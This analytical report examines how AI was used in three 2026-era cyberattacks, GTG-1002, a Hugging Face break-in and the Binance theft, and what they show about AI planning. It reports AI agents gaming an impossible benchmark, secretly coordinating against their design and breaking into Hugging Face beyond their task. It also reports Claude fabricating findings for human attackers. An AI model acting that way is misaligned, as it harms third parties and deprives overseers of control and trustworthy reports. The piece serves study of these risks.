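This matters for planning because the people in the first study had to carry out the chatbots' suggestions themselves, and may have received good plans that they lacked the skill to follow. RAND's main results are tasks solved, time and cost, which don't show whether a plan was bad or was good but carried out badly. A study of planning could ask participants to choose between possible routes before trying any, and have experts judge the choices without knowing which participants had AI help. Assigning the help at random would make it much safer to attribute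 any difference to the AI.

In one case, Sperisen and colleagues also saw a model use the progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved it time and money. This is a sensible choice for an attacker, but in a test it makes the second model look more capable than it is, unless the testers restore the target to its original state between attempts.

RAND's finding on active defenders is a recommendation, not a test result. Sperisen and colleagues argue that capture-the-flag tasks and undefended networks are becoming too easy, and that tests now need people who can detect an attack and respond to it. They acknowledge that such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. AI may also be making defenders better, and tests of attack alone don't measure this.

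## Who made the decisions in real attacks that used AI?

People chose the target in two of the three attacks described here. In the third, AI agents chose the target, and they attacked it partly because they were wrong about what they needed. None of the published accounts measures how well the AI predicted what code would do.

| | GTG-1002 (2025) | Hugging Face (July 2026) | Binance (October 2026) |
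|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | People | AI agents | People |
| Who chose the route? | People approved the main stages, and AI chose most steps within them | AI agents | Probably people |
| Who changed the plan after a failure? | Unclear | AI agents | Probably people |
| What errors did the AI make? | It reported false findings | It misjudged how a test was scored | Unknown |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

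In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. It called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

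People picked the target organisations and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to a spy.

How much of the work Claude did is a poor guide to who was in charge. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the times were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. The people did roughly 3% to 5% of the work by time, but they decided whether the attack went ahead and which data to keep. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected Claude's recommendations. If they approved nearly all of them, Claude was in effect making many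 of those decisions too.

It is also unclear how much of the route Claude planned. Anthropic says that Claude divided the attack into tasks for other copies of itself, but also that the group's own software tracked the attack and determined when to start the next phase. Claude had more freedom within a phase. In one network, it worked out without guidance which systems were valuable.

The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing and gave it tasks that looked harmless individually. A model misled this way can still choose a good next step, but it can't sensibly weigh the aims of an attack it doesn't know about.

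Anthropic says the group's software adapted its requests to what Claude had found. The company gives no example of a step that failed and what replaced it, so we can't tell whether Claude or a person usually changed the plan.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. One of the agents in the university test similarly reported a failed login as successful.

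These errors are about what has already happened, but they also make planning worse. If an agent wrongly treats a password as working, its predictions start from the wrong state, and even a perfect model of the software won't correct that. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though its evidence comes from 2025 models.

The campaign relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools. Claude also wrote some attack code, but it tested that code and read the responses, so it had less need to predict accurately what the code would do. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can do a lot of an attacker's work, but weak evidence that predicting what code does was decisive.

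### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files and the records of about 1,300 agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

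OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the first model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

#### How the agents chose a target

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 9 July, one of them noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might help and asked the others for login details. Another agent found some the next day and, early on 11 July, found a way to read private files on a Hugging Face server. The share of communicating agents that took part in the attack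 then rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%.

The agents seem to have reached their target through a series of small opportunities, without comparing it with other targets. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could have several motives, and the system found that 97 were interested in how the test was scored, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. They also report that agents often joined without a clear idea of how the break-in would help, hoping to find something useful.

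#### How they coordinated and changed plans

Some agents took charge and assigned work to others. One of them, which had organised much of the earlier cheating, sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

The agents also invented rules for pausing and vetoing actions, with mixed results. When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped replying, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the missing file. The first agent later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when none of them answered.

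The agents did change their plans when something failed. The one that had organised the earlier cheating sent others to check whether Hugging Face's network also ran the programs used in the test. They found no connection, and it seems to have dropped the idea, although its record ends soon afterwards. Another agent tried to force its own computer to reset and never came back, and the rest warned one another not to try the same thing.

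#### What they predicted, and what they got wrong

At least one agent clearly compared the likely results of its options before acting. Before submitting its work, it considered interfering with the grading program. It estimated a more than 90% chance that its existing answer was correct, a less than 5% chance that interfering would help, and a more than 20% chance that it would ruin the result, so it dropped the idea.

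This is lookahead based on a prediction about software. It is the most direct evidence in these cases that a model uses such predictions to choose its next step. But nobody checked whether the estimates were right, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

Other predictions were wrong. The agents' computers sometimes reset, and several agents tried to work out why. They first blamed a lack of memory, but dropped that theory when computers with plenty of free memory also reset. One agent assumed the interval before the next wave of resets would be the same as the last one and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the wave came much later. The agents couldn't see what was causing the resets, so their failure mostly shows how hard it is to predict a system that is largely hidden.

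The agents' most serious mistake was to misjudge how the test would be graded. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks, but they expected a second check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers alone would have earned full marks, and the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary for its main apparent purpose.

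The agents were competent enough to break into a company's systems, but they did it to deal with a check that didn't exist. They had some reason to expect the check. Their instructions said that other approaches would fail, and they read the paper on ExploitGym as describing such a check. They also couldn't test this by submitting an answer, because an agent stopped running once it had submitted. Being better at predicting what code does would not have corrected the mistake, since they had no access to the grading program.

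The number of agents may also have made up for poor foresight. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a particular weakness, at least one would find it 99.9% of the time. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so the real figure would be lower. But a discovery by one agent helped them all, and some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

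#### How it ended

The agents reached private database records and private code. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

Most of the agents therefore never had to decide when to stop, but a few set limits. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but only one in the published excerpts refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

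The investigation has limits as evidence of how well the agents planned. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though Wijk and colleagues say it disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, even though copies of the same model had joined the attack. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they worry that it made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

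### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it, according to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

Binance (2026) traced the preparation to June in its initial report. An engineer searching for a popular AI coding tool downloaded software the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a job-hunting site. The engineer interviewed with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company and downloaded malicious code.

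Reuters reports that on 20 October the attacker used the company's own AI tool, along with a compromised computer, to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The theft began from one of those systems nine days later.

People evidently chose the target. If the same group carried out both the June and September intrusions, as Binance's account implies, people also chose a different route after the first attempt failed. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance has not established that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

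Apart from hijacking the tool, the attackers could have carried out the reported steps without AI. Reuters notes, for example, that fake job interviews are a well-known hacking technique. The attackers may still have used AI to write messages or code, and a victim would find it hard to tell if they had.

The theft itself seems to have involved a lot of foresight. The attackers had set up a second way to move money that didn't depend on Binance's normal withdrawal system. Money kept leaving after Binance suspended withdrawals, so the company had to devise a new procedure to stop it. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Whoever planned this understood how the software would behave and may have expected Binance's response. There is no published evidence that an AI made the plan, and people have planned sophisticated thefts without AI.

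### Which parts of the claim do these cases bear on?

These cases are mostly evidence about decisions over a whole attack. GTG-1002 shows that attackers can get a lot of useful work from a model while making the main decisions themselves. A group with experienced planners may care more about a model's speed than its judgement. The Hugging Face agents show that models can also choose a target, divide up the work and change course without people, though these agents were pursuing a poorly chosen goal.

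The cases offer much less evidence about the next step. The agent that decided not to interfere with the grading program appears to have used a prediction about code, but that is one decision among a very large number. The incidents provide no measurements of how accurately the models predict what programs do.

### Why incidents are weak evidence about foresight

An incident doesn't show what the same attackers would have done without AI. GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally organised, and might have broken into the same organisations with more staff or more time. Claude at times performed several operations per second, which is good evidence that AI made the campaign faster, but not that the group chose better targets or routes. Anthropic compares the campaign with an earlier one in which people directed more of the work, but a different attacker or an easier target could explain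 any difference in results.

The companies that publish these accounts also have a stake in how readers interpret them. Anthropic sells Claude, and its report argues that the abilities useful to attackers also make the model crucial for defence. OpenAI was responsible for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Binance calls its attackers highly sophisticated, which makes its own failure look more excusable. The accounts may still be accurate, and Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed embarrassing facts, but outsiders can't check most of the details.

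Early accounts can also change quickly. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, pointed to one engineer's laptop. Four days later, the company described a campaign that had lasted months and involved several employees. Its investigation is still open, so its account of the AI tool's role may change too.

Attacks that fail early usually go unreported, though Binance says it prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. We don't know how many of those used AI, so we can't compare success rates with and without it.

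Published cases also leave out some successful attacks. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so it would miss an attacker running an open-weight model on private computers. It caught GTG-1002 because the activity went on for so long. An attacker who took one valuable file and left would have been harder to notice, so published cases may leave out some of the attackers who best judge when to stop.

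The Hugging Face records could allow a better test than the published accounts. They contain the agents' reasoning, their actions and the computers' responses, often in that order. Researchers with access could collect the predictions agents wrote before acting, check them against what happened, and see whether agents that predicted more accurately also made better choices. They would have to exclude the roughly 7% of records in which agents falsified some of the computers' responses, or at least the affected steps.
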